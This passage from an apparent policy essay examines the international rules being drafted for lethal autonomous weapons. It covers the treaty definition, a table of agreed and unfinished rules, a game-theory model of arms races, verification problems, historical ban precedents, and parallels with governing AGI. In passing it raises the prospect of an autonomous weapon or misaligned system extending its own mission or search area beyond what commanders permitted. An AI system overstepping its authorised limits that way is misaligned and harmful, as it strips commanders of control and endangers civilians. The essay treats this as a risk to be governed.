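An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the parts to be "functionally integrated". The final version requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a network, a different combination of sensors, software and launchers may carry out each attack, so lawyers cannot always say in advance what belongs to the weapon. That makes it harder to review weapons for legality, but it could be useful for safety, because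 on a broad reading, a frontier model in a distant data centre that chose targets for a drone fleet would count as part of the weapon. A decision-support system like Maven would still fall outside the definition as long as a person approves each strike.

The table lists the rules that the experts' chair and other delegates described in September, two rules that the ICRC (2026) asked states to add, and two that the experts left unfinished.

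| Rule | Status | Effect for civilians in ordinary war | Effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the laws of war | Agreed | Restates existing protection | Small, because a failing weapon may break the law whatever its users intend |
| Exercise human control and judgment | Agreed | Good, if people have time and information | Good, if people can also stop the weapon |
| Be able to understand the weapon's expected effects | Agreed | Excludes the most erratic weapons | Potentially large, because it could exclude frontier models |
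| Reduce risks throughout the weapon's life | Agreed | Fewer errors | Fewer errors and hijackings |
| Keep people responsible | Agreed | Discourages reckless use | Small, because punishment comes after the harm |
| Ban weapons that target people | ICRC proposal | Large | Makes massacres and coups harder |
| Attack only objects that are military by nature | ICRC proposal | Large | Narrows what a faulty weapon may attack |
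| Review weapons again after changes | Unfinished | Catches some new errors | Could catch a fault before an update spreads it to every copy |
| Limit how far a weapon can change its own mission | Unfinished | Keeps attacks where commanders intended | Restricts a misaligned system directly |

The delegates were mostly thinking about civilians and soldiers' legal duties, and most of the agreed rules would matter mainly in ordinary war. The requirement to understand a weapon's effects could do more to reduce catastrophic risk. Developers cannot fully predict a frontier model's behaviour, so a government that applied the requirement strictly could not connect one to weapons, though a looser reading might require knowing only what the weapon does on average.

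Armies also have a reason to apply it loosely. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist cited earlier for his cost estimates for drone swarms, argues in an essay for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, that predictability becomes a weakness when autonomous weapons fight each other, because an enemy can exploit a weapon it can predict. Designers therefore want a weapon that their own side can predict but the enemy can't, and the easiest way to confuse the enemy may be to let the software improvise more.

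The agreed rule on control is also flexible. Italy described human judgment and control as something people exercise "directly or indirectly". A commander who only picks an area and launches drones into it, as in the reported test near Bakhmut, could claim to have exercised control indirectly.

The gaps in the rules matter more for AI safety than for ordinary law. France listed reviews of modified systems and limits on a system changing its own mission parameters among the subjects that still need work, and the United States agreed that the experts had run out of time on modifications. A weapon that can extend its own search area or flight time can expand what it is permitted to do. The chair's summary also doesn't mention a cap on how many weapons may run the same software, which would be the most direct protection against many weapons failing in the same way.

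The ICRC's proposals would help mainly against misuse. A tank is a military object by nature, but a house becomes one only when soldiers use it. If armies could buy only weapons built to recognise tanks, radars and warships, anyone plotting to use them against a crowd would first have to replace the software. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the September text good enough to start negotiations, though the text did not reflect all the progress the experts had made.

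### Why rivals build weapons they would rather ban

Suppose two rival states, A and B, would both prefer a world without autonomous weapons, but each fears being the only one to give them up. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with state A's first.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks the chance that B will hold back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average. Building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. Two governments that want restraint, but are each only 60 per cent sure that the other will hold back, will both build and get 2 each instead of the 4 each they would get if both held back.

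Verification reduces how much the two sides need to trust each other. If inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of catching B early enough for A to build as well, then when B cheats, A usually gets 2 instead of 0, for an average of 1.8. A should then hold back if *p* is above one-sixth. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, *p* must be above one-half.

Some governments would rather be the only one with the weapons. If that outcome is worth 5 to a government instead of 3, it does better by building whatever the other side does, so trust doesn't help. Inspections still can, because a government caught cheating provokes the other side into building and gets 2. Once the chance of detection is above one in three, cheating is worth less on average than the 4 from mutual restraint.

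The argument assumes that both sides prefer mutual restraint to a mutual buildup. Aguirre argues that major powers have a selfish reason to prefer restraint, because their lead rests on decades of spending and a weapon that improves as fast as software could erase it. He also thinks autonomous weapons make accidental escalation more likely. If these weapons would save 50,000 soldiers in a war, and a nuclear war would kill a billion people, then raising the chance of nuclear war by 1 in 20,000 would cancel out the lives saved. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that clashes with fewer human deaths might be less likely to escalate, which would reverse the calculation.

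An outnumbered country may also disagree with the assumption. Ukraine's leaders might well prefer both armies building these weapons to neither building them, since the larger army has the advantage without them. Inspections cannot change that preference. They help governments that want a ban but do not trust their rivals to follow it, and Russia may not be one of those governments if it meant what it told the September meeting about the benefits of autonomous weapons.

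### Why software is hard to inspect

Missiles are large, few and slow to build. Satellites can photograph their silos, and under the New START treaty of 2010 Russia and the United States could each inspect the other up to 18 times a year to check its declarations. An inspector's count of the warheads on a missile would stay accurate for a while.

A software update may be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous, so an inspector would have to read the code to tell the difference. No army wants to show its code to a rival who might find a flaw to exploit. Even if it did, it could install a different version after the inspector left. Wreckage may not show whether a drone was autonomous either, because an army could fit its autonomous drones with antennas it did not intend to use.

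France said the September text included verification measures, but the chair's summary does not mention states inspecting each other's weapons. Inspectors could more easily check physical limits, such as how many drones a state owns, how far they can fly and whether launchers need a crew. Governments could also agree to keep tamper-resistant records of who approved each attack and show them to investigators after a disputed attack. These measures would not prove that a person makes every decision, but limits on numbers and range would help whether or not one does.

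### A ban that held and one that failed

In 1995 the members of the CCW banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before such weapons had spread. No army is known to have used them regularly since. The ban has no inspectors, but armies had little need for blinding lasers, and they kept the lasers they needed to measure distances and guide bombs.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons programme. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the government blamed tainted meat. Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

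Autonomous weapons are far more useful to armies than blinding lasers, and a secret programme would be at least as easy to hide as the Soviet one. The laser ban suggests starting with a narrow category of weapons that armies can do without. Weapons that hunt individual people are the most likely candidate, though the fighting in Ukraine has made them more attractive.

### An early test for governing powerful AI?

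Aguirre's essay argues that autonomous weapons matter partly as practice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. He lists these parallels:

- A race to build the technology is both natural and dangerous.
- Armed forces may get involved in AGI, and are certain to be involved in autonomous weapons.
- The same is true of national governments, whose involvement in AGI he considers likely.
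- Secrecy is likely, and some information may be dangerous to publish.
- Both raise serious questions about ethics and responsibility.
- Unpredictability and loss of control are central problems.
- Early versions are dangerous because they are incompetent, and later ones because they are competent.

Bodies that set rules for AI, such as the OECD, tend to leave out military matters because that makes agreement easier. Aguirre objects that this gives governments no practice in handling the disputes that would matter most in a race to build AGI. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start, because most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, the public disliked them and few companies were lobbying for them.

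One doubt is that autonomous weapons are hard to distinguish from other weapons. A critic compared the problem to banning false stories from social media feeds, and thought that requiring a human in the loop would achieve little if that person pressed "confirm" every time. Aguirre answered that experts had come up with workable ideas once they met. The experts in Geneva eventually agreed on a definition, but within six weeks EJIL: Talk! had identified important questions that the definition leaves open.

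The critic also argued that treaties about war would be the wrong tool if companies build the most advanced AI for science or profit, and put the chance of this at 30 per cent or more. Aguirre conceded that weapons rules would then be less relevant and that civilian bodies would matter more. Companies do build today's frontier models, which supports the critic's point. But governments are also involved, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, and a treaty between states can bind companies through national law.

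The November result counts against Aguirre's hope of an easy first agreement. Public opinion and most governments supported his position, yet the conference could not agree on the word "negotiate". The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum made a better forecast, writing that military cooperation on AI weapons looked relatively easy but would become harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. Aguirre wrote before the full-scale war in Ukraine made clear how useful they were.

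The result supports his view that the two problems are alike. Rivalry and military value obstructed the talks, and both would probably be greater for AGI, which could help with every kind of weapon. But the failure of 128 states to agree under a rule that lets any one of them block a decision doesn't show that AGI is ungovernable. A few powers bargaining directly might do better, as the United States and China did with their short promise on nuclear launch. They might also find the most capable AI easier to inspect than drones. Training it currently takes huge data centres that satellites can see and specialised chips that inspectors could count, whereas the computer that makes a drone autonomous can fit in a hand.
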